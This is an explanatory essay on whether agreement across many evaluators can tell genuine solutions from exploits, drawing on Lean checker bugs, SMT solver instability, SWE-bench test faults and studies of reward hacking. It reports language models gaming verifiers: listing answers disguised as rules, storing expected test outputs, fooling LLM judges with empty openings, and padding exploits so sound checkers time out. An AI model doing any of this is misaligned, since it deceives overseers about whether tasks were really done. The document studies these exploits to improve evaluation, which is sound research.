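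The same release fixed a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could use the fault to prove False. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use this runtime. That reason doesn't apply to lean4lean, which is mostly written in Lean.

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent mistakes long before anyone applied it to Lean. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs.

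Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

In a later paper, *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson looked for the causes. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, apparently because parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors seemed quite different but still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult for several approaches. The researchers doubted that writing the programs in different languages would have helped much.

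The student programs that Knight and Leveson tested in the 1980s are only a rough guide to Lean checkers. Developers of Lean checkers can test them on a common collection of invalid files, which should remove many shared errors once they are found. But Knight and Leveson used random inputs, while an optimiser or an attacker can search for the rare file on which the checkers fail together. Joint failures are also harder to detect by comparing proof checkers, because two checkers that misjudge the same invalid file both accept it, whereas programs with complicated outputs may both be wrong and still disagree.

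### A wrong statement passes every correct checker

Suppose a task setter wants to know whether some even natural number n satisfies n − 5 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic none does, because the only solution, 5, is odd. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0 and n = 2 gives an immediate proof. If the translator forgot this rule, the proof is an exploit of the translation, and adding further correct kernels to the family won't expose it.

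Ammanamanchi and colleagues found many faulty translations in their audit, but they mechanically confirmed only about 8% of the warnings. Someone has to judge the rest, and many may be harmless. Not every confirmed fault creates an exploit. If a mistranslation makes a theorem false, the problem becomes impossible instead of too easy, because a sound checker will reject every attempted proof.

The mistake may also come earlier in the file than the theorem. A Lean file can declare variables and assumptions and use them in later theorems. If those assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is worthless, even though the line that states it may look right. Rute warned in December 2025 that an AI could use inconsistent variables to make a worthless proof look believable, though he said such tricks had been rare so far.

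The check of a much larger proof shows how people guard against this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats the correctness of the statement separately from the validity of the proof.

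Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement. Volunteers put it in a file that depended only on Mathlib. They then used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement.

The definitions a theorem relies on matter too, because changing Mathlib's definition of a prime number, for example, could change what a theorem means without changing its text. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. The theorems also depended on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

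These checks rule out a substituted statement or an altered definition. They can't show that the official statement means what mathematicians intend. That assurance depends on the judgement of the people who vetted it. If they had made a mistake, the comparison programs and kernels would not have detected it. The LessWrong essay recommends treating formal definitions with the suspicion that mathematicians reserve for new axioms.

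### Errors learned from common data

Reward models trained on the same annotators' judgments can all learn the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores are combined. An ensemble might use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest.

"Helping or Herding?" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tests two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same preference data with different random seeds. In the other, the pretraining seeds also differ. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining helped more. But reward hacking continued, because all the members made similar errors on some features. For instance, policies trained for helpfulness increasingly wrote their answers as lists, even with an ensemble.

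A small calculation shows why. Suppose each reward model scores an answer as

rᵢ = c + 0.5·f + eᵢ·z

Here c is the quality of the content, f is the amount of list formatting, and z is another irrelevant feature. The error eᵢ varies randomly between models, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the models have learned to overvalue lists by the same amount, 0.5.

If the ensemble has five members with independent errors on z, averaging reduces the standard deviation of that error from 1 to about 0.45 but leaves the error on lists at 0.5. An answer with f = 4 gains 2 undeserved points from every member, so taking the lowest score in the ensemble doesn't remove them. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove them either, because every member makes the same error on lists.

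Coste, Anwar and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). When they used an ensemble of reward models to pick the best of many answers, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement practically eliminated the decline in quality that heavy optimisation usually causes. However, they measured quality with a larger reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. If that model wrongly favoured some style, answers in that style would have counted as good.

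In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) later combined the models themselves by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. In their summarisation experiments, averaging made the reward less sensitive to wrongly labelled comparisons, and policies trained on the averaged model usually beat those trained on an individual model. They acknowledged that averaging doesn't remove every bias in the preference data. If each of the original models favours long summaries, the averaged model probably will too.

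Language-model judges also share errors, even when different companies develop them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one of their training runs, the policy stopped solving problems and produced only short phrases that usually introduce a solution. The judge often accepted these phrases, even though it had been given the correct answer.

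The openings, which a policy had found by training against one judge, also fooled judges it had never encountered, including leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In some cases a single punctuation mark was enough. This may be because the judges had learned from similar text, in which careful-looking openings tend to precede correct solutions. The trick's success rate varied greatly between judges and sets of problems, and many of these answers would therefore be accepted less than half the time across a broad family of judges.

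Huang and colleagues' results were also mixed. One small verifier almost never accepted the meaningless answers that fooled several other judges. Adding it to a family of evaluators would help with those particular exploits, but another judge that is fooled by them would only raise their acceptance rate.

### The reply that the family was too narrow

A defender of the hypothesis can say that all these exploits would fail in a wider family of evaluators. With enough other kernels, those that reject the Collatz disproof would outnumber those that accepted it. The trivial proof would fail on a correct translation of the subtraction problem, and new annotators who disliked lists would mark down answers formatted as lists.

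In its weakest form, this reply is true of every exploit by definition. An exploit fails the intended criterion, so an evaluator that applied that criterion perfectly would reject it. If a family of evaluators gives this perfect evaluator a probability of 0.6, any exploit has an acceptance rate of at most 0.4. But we can also weight a family against a genuine solution, just as adding copies of the arena's always-rejecting program made the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 evaluator-narrow. So the existence of a family that rejects a solution is no evidence that the solution is an exploit.

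The reply has more substance if someone chooses the family of evaluators before seeing the exploit, for reasons unrelated to it, and uses the same family for every solution. One such family is the current release of each major Lean checker. On 25 July, it would have included a version of nanoda that rejected the Collatz disproof. But the official kernel and lean4lean still accepted the disproof, so the family would have needed at least two more kernels that rejected it to bring the acceptance rate below one half, to 2/5.

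By contrast, Zhao and colleagues trained a new judge on examples of empty openings labelled as wrong, which made it much better at rejecting them. The repair is useful, but the new judge's rejection of those openings is hardly independent evidence that they are exploits, because its developers had already decided that they were. A fair test of the wider family would use exploits nobody knew about when the judge was trained.

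The LessWrong essay contains a more interesting version of the reply. Its two authors, who give their names as Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator and get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, who must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

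Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that manipulate Lean code, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by models, but he argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, the Collatz disproof passed a malformed definition directly to the kernel. If that definition is written as ordinary source code and given back to Lean, the front end reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could run this check on every definition in a proof and list the ones that fail.

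This check doesn't depend on knowing the bug, so it adds something that another copy of the same kernel would not. It is likely to flag some innocent definitions, since honest programs can generate code that can't be written out and read back correctly. Thomas proposes using it to decide what to inspect, which is easier to defend than treating every failure as proof of an exploit.

Max is betting that at least one exploit will get through. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs. He also says his experience in computer security has taught him not to assume that anyone can find every hole. He concedes that the Collatz disproof would not have won him the bet, because human reviewers and Claude could tell that it was cheating. Thomas admits that his analysis barely addresses wrong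 statements.

A checker with a formal proof of its own soundness is a better addition to a family than another ordinary program, because the proof covers files that nobody has thought of yet. Breitner regards such checkers as the real remedy for the bugs of 2026. His checker con-leche was one of two verified checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Someone still has to check those formal proofs and trust the computer that runs the checker. A verified checker would also accept the proof that 2 − 5 = 0, because that equation follows from Lean's rules.

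It is less clear what could serve as a verified checker for answers in ordinary language. Developers can recruit annotators with different backgrounds, or have experts spend longer on each answer, before they know which answers will cause trouble. This may reveal that only some people liked the lists. But if nearly all annotators like them, a wider family of evaluators will approve of them too, and anyone who still calls the lists an exploit needs other evidence of what the task setter wanted.

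## Genuine solutions that only some evaluators accept

The hypothesis also fails if most evaluators in a reasonable family reject a genuine solution. This can happen because the evaluators are incomplete or their tests are bad. It can also happen without any mistake, when the evaluators are judging different tasks.

### When a solver has to find the proof

Unlike Lean's kernel, many tools for verifying software have to find a proof as well as check it. A programmer writes a program and states what it should do. The tool turns each claim into a logical formula, called a query, and passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that would make the formula true.

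The tool uses the solver to search for values that make the opposite of the claim true. If the solver returns "unsat", the claim has no counterexample and the tool accepts it. If the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the tool can't accept the claim, even if the claim is correct.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate the process with this query:

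x < 0 and y < 0 and (x + y > 0 or x · y < 0)

They use Z3, a solver that Bjørner wrote with Leonardo de Moura. One part of Z3 treats each comparison as a yes-or-no variable, and another part applies the rules of arithmetic.

1. The formula requires x < 0 and y < 0, so Z3 sets both to true.
2. Z3 guesses that x + y > 0 is true. The arithmetic part reports a conflict, because two negative numbers have a negative sum.
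3. Z3 goes back and sets x + y > 0 to false, so x · y < 0 has to be true.
4. The arithmetic part reports another conflict, because two negative numbers have a positive product. Z3 has no guesses left to change and answers "unsat".

Real queries can run to thousands of lines, and a solver can't try every combination, so it relies on rules of thumb for what to guess next and what to ignore. The solver's results can therefore depend on details that have no logical importance, such as variable names, statement order, the random seed or the solver version. Cebeci and colleagues call this instability.

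The first statement in their smallest example is that A(0) or B(0) is true, and the second is that A(x) and B(x) are both false for every x. These contradict each other at x = 0, so the right answer is "unsat". But Z3 can't apply the second statement to every number, so the query limits it to numbers that appear inside A. Z3 also ignores any term that doesn't affect its current guess. If it guesses that B(0) is true, the first statement holds whatever A(0) is, so Z3 ignores A(0) and never applies the second statement to 0.

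| First guess | What follows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A(0) is true | Z3 applies the second statement to 0 | unsat |
| A(0) is false | B(0) must be true, so Z3 ignores A(0) | unknown |
| B(0) is true | Z3 ignores A(0) | unknown |
| B(0) is false | A(0) must be true, so Z3 applies the second statement to 0 | unsat |

When Cebeci and colleagues altered Z3 to make these four guesses equally likely, it succeeded half the time. If the evaluator family is this altered Z3 run with every possible random seed, the query's acceptance rate is exactly one half. A correct program that needed three such queries to succeed, each with its own random guesses, would pass only one time in eight, which would make it evaluator-narrow.

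### Eleven unstable queries

Cebeci and colleagues traced the causes of instability in 11 queries. Four came from TPot, a tool for verifying C programs, four from bug reports and correspondence with developers, and three from the public Mariposa benchmark. Bugs in Z3 made six of the queries unstable, and three patches fixed them. Unsuitable settings made two others unstable. In the remaining three, Z3 worked as designed, but the developers of the verification tools had expected it to behave differently, as in the example with A and B.

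One of the settings problems involved a list of powers of 2, including 2⁸, 2³² and 2⁶⁴. The tool defined each power as twice the one before, so proving the value of 2⁶⁴ from scratch meant applying the definition 64 times. A limit in the settings stopped Z3 after about 32. Z3 could succeed if it happened to work on the smaller powers first, because it could then reuse those steps, so whether it proved some correct arithmetic depended on the random seed. Raising the limit solved the problem.

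Another query succeeded with every random seed, but failed with every seed after the tool renamed its variables and functions in a standard way. If the family varies only the seed, the acceptance rate is 1 for the first version and 0 for the second, though both make the same claim. Z3 was sorting the alternatives in the query partly by name, and the tool had configured it to try them from left to right. As with renaming a variable in a proof, the failure came from the evaluator.

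Trying many variants doesn't always reveal the problem, because a flaw they all share can hide a genuine solution as well as an exploit. Mariposa is also a tool that measures instability by making changes such as renaming variables and reordering statements. For three of the TPot queries, every variant timed out after 60 seconds on the original Z3. After the patches, Z3 solved them in less than a second. All the variants had hit the same bug, so a family built from them would have given three valid queries an acceptance rate of 0.

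Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most of the instability users experience comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. They accept that solvers will always need rules of thumb, because the underlying problems are hard. They chose their 11 queries unsystematically, starting with ones that had puzzled them, so six out of 11 is not an estimate of how often solver bugs are responsible.

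### A correct proof that a checker declines

Checking a finished proof is much more predictable, but a valid proof can still be too demanding for some checkers. In the Lean Kernel Arena, 27 of the 36 checkers accept the large valid file navier-stokes-euler, lean4lean rejects it, and the other eight reach no verdict.

One of those eight is kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, it declines the file after about seven minutes of processor time. The arena lists no reason. The file's size alone can't explain this, because kiota accepts the Mathlib file, which is about four times as large.

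A checker rejects a file when it reports that the proof is invalid. The arena counts a file as declined if the checker doesn't process it, for example because it doesn't support some feature of Lean, or if the checker crashes or times out. Declined files are left out of the arena's correctness scores, so Kiota has no wrong verdicts on its record, although it declined three valid files and two invalid ones.

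Some developers have their checkers decline files to avoid false rejections. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes this policy for declarations the checker doesn't yet support. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* documents a kernel that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine and reports running out of resources as a decline.

Two files in the arena, the valid unfold-before-literal and the invalid unfold-before-literal-bad, show why the policy matters. Kiota declines both, using 0.17 seconds and about 58 megabytes of memory on each. Lean4lean rejects both, using about 0.78 seconds and 245 megabytes on each. Because the figures for the two files are almost identical, each checker probably stops at the same point in both, before it reaches whatever makes one of them invalid. If so, lean4lean rejects the invalid file only by luck, and its rejection of the valid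 one is not evidence against the proof. The official kernel distinguishes the two files but takes 14.5 seconds to accept the valid one.

The reason lean4lean rejects navier-stokes-euler is less clear. lean4lean checks certain basic definitions against expected ones, so it is sensitive to the version of Lean. In a February 2026 discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena, Breitner wrote that lean4lean had begun to run into problems after he updated some of the tests. A version mismatch may or may not be the cause here.

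Because a decline counts as a failure to accept, navier-stokes-euler has an acceptance rate of 27/36, or 75%, so it isn't evaluator-narrow relative to the whole arena. If the family were instead the official kernel, lean4lean and kiota, with equal probabilities, the acceptance rate would be 1/3, the same as for an exploit that one checker out of three accepts.

One could instead count only the checkers that reach a verdict. The rate for navier-stokes-euler then rises to 27/28, or about 96%, while the rate for the proof of False stays at about 3%. This separates the two files better, but an attacker could pad an exploit with so much extra work that the sound checkers run out of time or memory and only the faulty one reaches a verdict.

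### When the rules leave the answer open

Lean checkers also disagree about files whose correct verdict nobody has settled. The arena has 30 of these corner cases and doesn't penalize a checker for either verdict. The official kernel rejects one of them, a 736-byte file called imax-nested-absorption, but 24 of the 36 checkers accept it.

In the same discussion, Breitner asked whether an independent checker should copy everything the official kernel does, including cases where the kernel is incomplete, or whether it may accept more. Until somebody answers this, the intended criterion doesn't determine whether such a file is a genuine solution.

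The developers had already settled a similar case in January 2026. Nanoda accepted theorems whose statements weren't propositions, but the official kernel didn't. Breitner said nobody could use this to prove False, but he thought it best for checkers to agree. Bailey then added the missing check to nanoda.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check the fix. These tests come with the project developers' own fix, so they may check for details that another correct fix doesn't share.

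OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). OpenAI's summary attributes all of these to tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also includes faults in the problem descriptions.

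In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that it used the type information in the code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not mentioned in the description. A model could meet every requirement in the description and still fail because it had given its function another name.

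In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults in one function together, and the tests covered all three. The description covered only one, so models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The tests are wrong for the task that the models received, though they might be good if the task were to fix all three faults. Changing either the tests or the description could fix the problem.

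OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. These 82 remained even though three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove such faults.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Its fix could be a genuine solution, but passing was poor evidence of programming skill, because an equally good programmer who had never seen the release notes would probably have failed.

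OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too, after a review found faults in about 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Tasks taken from real projects were often too strict, too vague or misleading.

New tests meant to catch exploits can also reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write extra tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose original tests were weak. Before using each test, Rajan ran it on the project's own correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct fix. One test expected a function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. Another crashed because it supplied the same argument twice.

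If the same proportion held for each task, a family that drew one of these tests at random would accept the correct fix only 38% of the time, making it evaluator-narrow. A language-model judge didn't solve the problem. Rajan rechecked eight tests that the judge had rated as able to catch an exploit, and six rejected the correct fix.

Running each test on a known correct solution is an effective way to find broken tests, but it requires having such a solution and misses tests that are merely too strict. For example, the project's own fix defines a function called `get_annotation`, so it passes the test that requires a function with that name.

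### A circuit that works on one chip

The physical setting of a test can also determine whether a solution passes. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson described an example in which he wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be changed by loading a new configuration.

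Thompson had a computer search for the circuit, starting with random configurations for a block of 100 cells and testing each one on the real chip. The computer then combined and altered the best configurations to make new ones, and repeated this for several thousand generations. The final circuit could tell the tones apart without a clock, the component that digital circuits normally use to measure time.

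Some cells mattered even though no wiring connected them to the output. The circuit evidently relied on physical effects that designers normally try to avoid. When Thompson loaded the configuration onto a different part of the same chip, it worked less well. In a 1998 follow-up, he wrote that such circuits usually malfunction on a slightly different chip or at a different temperature.

Suppose the evaluator family consists of the same tone test on many chips of the same model. If most of them reject the configuration, it is evaluator-narrow. Whether it is also an exploit depends on the task:

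- If the task was to make this chip tell the tones apart, the configuration is a genuine solution. The results on other chips are irrelevant, just as a key isn't faulty because it doesn't fit the house next door.
- If the task was to find a configuration for any chip of this model, the configuration fails the intended criterion. The test on one chip accepted it anyway, so it is an exploit of that test.

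The configuration and its behaviour are the same under both descriptions. The first fits Thompson's experiment better because he was exploring what evolution could do without the usual rules of circuit design, whereas the second would fit the aims of a manufacturer who wanted to sell thousands of copies.

Even a task about one chip usually needs a family of tests. A buyer would probably want the chip to keep working on a warm day, so the family should include tests of that chip at several temperatures. In the 1998 work, Thompson tested circuits under widely varying physical conditions during evolution, to favour those that would work in all of them.

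The example also makes it harder to say what counts as a change to the evaluator. Moving the configuration file to another chip changes the evaluator if the solution is the file, but replaces most of the solution if the solution is the configured chip. Somebody has to decide what the solution is before the terms solution-narrow and evaluator-narrow can apply.

### Tasks that belong to one evaluator

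For some tasks, the criterion itself refers to a particular evaluator. Suppose Maria's uncle loves old railway timetables, and she gives him one from 1932 for his birthday. He is delighted. If she offered it to 100 other people, perhaps three would want it. That 3% acceptance rate would be about the same as the rate for the proof of False in the arena, even though nothing is wrong with the present.

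Asking the other people whether they want the timetable changes the task, because the criterion was that her uncle should like it. Maria could keep the task the same by asking them whether her uncle would like it. His wife and friends could answer that fairly well, and most would probably say yes. Strangers would know too little about him, so their answers would be closer to declining to judge than to rejecting the timetable.

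The uncle's verdict can still be wrong. He might dislike the present but praise it out of politeness, or like it only until he notices that a page is missing. If Maria wanted to please him and got only polite praise, the present is an exploit in the sense used here, even though she meant well. The useful variations keep the same person and change the circumstances. For example, she could ask him again a month later, or have somebody else ask him when she isn't there.

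For a few tasks of this kind, acceptance by many evaluators is a warning sign. A correct password should open only one account, and a key should open only one lock. A key that opens most of the locks on a street is probably a master key or a burglar's tool.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

A second evaluator's rejection therefore shows only that the two evaluators disagree. Either may be wrong, the rules may leave the case open, or the two may be assessing different things. Someone has to find out which explanation is right before blaming the solution or the evaluator.

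A rejection can still be a reason to look more closely at a solution, and it is a stronger reason when exploits are more common. Suppose an evaluator has accepted 1,000 solutions, of which 20 are exploits. A second evaluator rejects all 20 exploits and 5% of the genuine solutions, roughly the share of valid files that lean4lean rejects. It therefore rejects 49 genuine solutions, and only 20 of its 69 rejections, or 29%, are exploits. Discarding everything it rejects would remove every exploit, but also more than twice as many genuine solutions.

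Finding the cause took Cebeci and colleagues several days of one person's work per query, after a few months of training. They often looked for a version of the query that succeeded and compared Z3's record of that run with its record of a failed one. They found the first point where the two runs differed, changed Z3 to remove the difference, and repeated this until both runs succeeded. They also wrote out by hand the proof they expected Z3 to find, to see which step was missing.

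The expected proof was useful because it gave a reason to believe the claim was correct without relying on Z3's verdict. The engineers in OpenAI's audit could likewise compare each test with the problem description. Counting how many evaluators accept a solution takes much less work, but it doesn't provide evidence that is independent of the evaluators' verdicts.

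## Tests that change the evaluator, and what they found

A disagreement between two evaluators is easier to interpret if the second is the first with one known change. If that change shouldn't matter to a genuine solution, a solution that passes the first evaluator but fails the second probably depended on something irrelevant. Several such tests appeared in 2026, mostly for language models trained with rewards from automatic checkers.

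### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduced Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which renames the objects in a puzzle. The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a collection of logic problems about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write the shortest logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains by their features.

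Their simplest example has two trains. Train0 has a red car, car0, and is eastbound. Train1 has a blue car, car1, and is westbound. A genuine solution is the rule that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The exploit repeats the labels, stating that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. An evaluator that checks only whether the answer labels these two trains correctly accepts both.

The test makes a copy of the puzzle with the same colours and other attributes but new names for all the trains and cars, so train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The evaluator then checks the model's original answer against the copy. The rule about red cars still picks out t1 and leaves out t2, but the list fails because it doesn't mention t1. Matching answers against a reference answer wouldn't work, because there are many ways to write the same rule.

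An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The model answers only once, and the tester doesn't need its parameters or written reasoning. As with the coloured boxes, reversing the renaming in the answer would give the same result.

The shortcuts took two forms. On one puzzle, GPT-5-mini openly listed the eastbound trains. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, that a train is eastbound if it has one of several particular cars. Renaming exposes both forms. Helff and colleagues take the second as a sign that training may also encourage models to conceal shortcuts. But the puzzle asks for a rule, so a model that has found only a list has an ordinary reason to phrase that list as a rule.

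### Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles

The test set has 1,000 puzzles in four difficulty tiers of 250. Helff and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers and supplies the reward. The models they list as trained this way gave these results:

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Solved after renaming, hardest 250 |
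|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |

(For GPT-5-mini at high effort, the paper's text gives 84 shortcuts, but its table adds up to 83.)

The choice of evaluator can reverse the ranking of two models. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5-nano would pass the original evaluator about 77% of the time, counting both shortcuts and genuine solutions, compared with about 50% for GPT-5. After renaming, GPT-5-nano's score drops to 3%, while GPT-5's stays at 50%.

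Eight other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but the evidence is mixed. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that had this training also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training than OLMo-3, produced 13 shortcuts, which fits their explanation but is a small number.

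Shortcuts also increased with the amount of computation used to answer. As GPT-5-mini's effort rose from low to high, its shortcuts increased from 0 to 83, and its rate of genuine solutions to the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy on the original puzzles and the other on renamed ones. Throughout both runs, they also tracked the reward each copy would have earned from the other evaluator.

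For the copy trained on the original puzzles, the two rewards stayed close until about step 250. After that, the original evaluator's reward kept rising while the renamed evaluator's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the evaluator, so the original evaluator's weakness very probably caused the shortcuts, at least in a model of this size.

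### A list that renaming misses

A near-zero gap shows that the model's answers didn't depend on names. A model can still memorise the examples without using names, by listing each train's complete description.

Suppose every train has three cars, and each car has one of 4 colours, 2 lengths, 3 roofs and 5 loads. That makes 120 kinds of car and 120³ = 1,728,000 kinds of train. The correct rule is that a train is eastbound if at least one of its cars is red, and the puzzle shows ten different eastbound trains. A model could write out the full descriptions of those ten trains and join them with "or".

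Renaming has no effect on this answer because it contains no names. The answer also passes on the original puzzle, because the correct rule depends only on a train's description, so no westbound train can have the same description as an eastbound one. The test therefore counts it as a genuine solution.

But the answer is almost useless for new trains. Of the 1,728,000 kinds of train, 999,000 have at least one red car, and the answer matches only ten of those. If all kinds are equally common, it matches about one new eastbound train in 100,000, which is barely better than a list of names, which would match none.

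Testing this answer on new trains would reveal its flaw, and so would limiting its length. The goal of the puzzle is to find the shortest rule, but the ten descriptions contain 120 conditions, while the correct rule needs only one, about colour.

The same limitation applies to the training experiment. Helff and colleagues say the renamed evaluator eliminated shortcuts, but the comparison could reveal only shortcuts that use names. If the second copy had started listing full descriptions, both evaluators would have rewarded it equally, so the gap between them would still have been zero.

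### Tests the agent never sees

The usual way to catch memorised answers is to hold back some of the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how well this works for coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. To make cheating easy, they put the tests and the script that ran them in the agent's working folder, where it could read or change both.

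Before each run, they removed 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. When the agent finished, they ran its program on these held-out tests and flagged it if it had passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test.

They tried three agents from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This produced 462 programs, and the held-out tests flagged 14 of them. Gabor and colleagues then reviewed the flagged programs by hand:

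- Seven were clear cases of reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers to visible tests.
- Three used heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work for many inputs but not all. A program might solve small cases by trying every possibility, for example, and return 0 for anything larger.
- Four were honest attempts. Three were too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

Gabor and colleagues classify heuristics as misaligned behaviour, not reward hacking. But if the task is to handle every allowed input, a heuristic program that passes the visible tests is an exploit by the definition used here. On that reading, 10 of the 14 flagged programs (71%) were exploits. The other four were honest failures, and each failed only one held-out test. Requiring two failures would avoid these false alarms but might miss some exploits.

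At least six other programs got through. Three were heuristics written by Claude Code. They passed all the tests, including the held-out ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. More tests from the same collection would probably have had the same gaps, so adding them wouldn't have helped much. The other three programs stored expected answers for problems whose tests were faulty.

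### When the answer key is wrong

Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, because either the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or some tests broke the rules in the problem statement. In one of these problems, the expected output was completely arbitrary, so a program could hardly pass without storing it.

Codex stored test answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, no agent did this more than 2.1% of the time. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is large.

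Holding back some of the tests can't fix a faulty answer key, because a correct program that prints a different valid output will fail the held-out tests too. The faulty key also gives an agent a reason to cheat, because an honest solution would get no credit, while an agent that reads the visible answers can at least pass the visible tests.

This also makes it harder to say which programs are exploits. For example, an agent might repair a faulty test so that it accepts every valid output. Gabor and colleagues note that one could reasonably consider such a repair harmless or even desirable.

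### A judge that reads the program

Gabor and colleagues also gave each program to a language-model judge, along with the problem statement, and asked whether it was reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The judge read the code instead of running it, so gaps in the tests didn't affect its verdict. They tested several judges on 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors on the unambiguous problems, and GPT-5 made one, mistaking an adjustable setting in a legitimate program for a heuristic. The judges made more errors on the ambiguous problems, though people might also disagree about many of those cases.

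The comparison makes the judges look somewhat better than they are. Gabor and colleagues manually reviewed programs that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest. They treated the remaining programs as legitimate, so a hack that every method missed would usually not count as an error.

Contest programs are also short. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and that used a judge on longer, more complicated tasks. METR's judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of legitimate attempts as hacks, compared with about 1% for GPT-5 on the contest problems. Both judges missed about 17% of the hacks.

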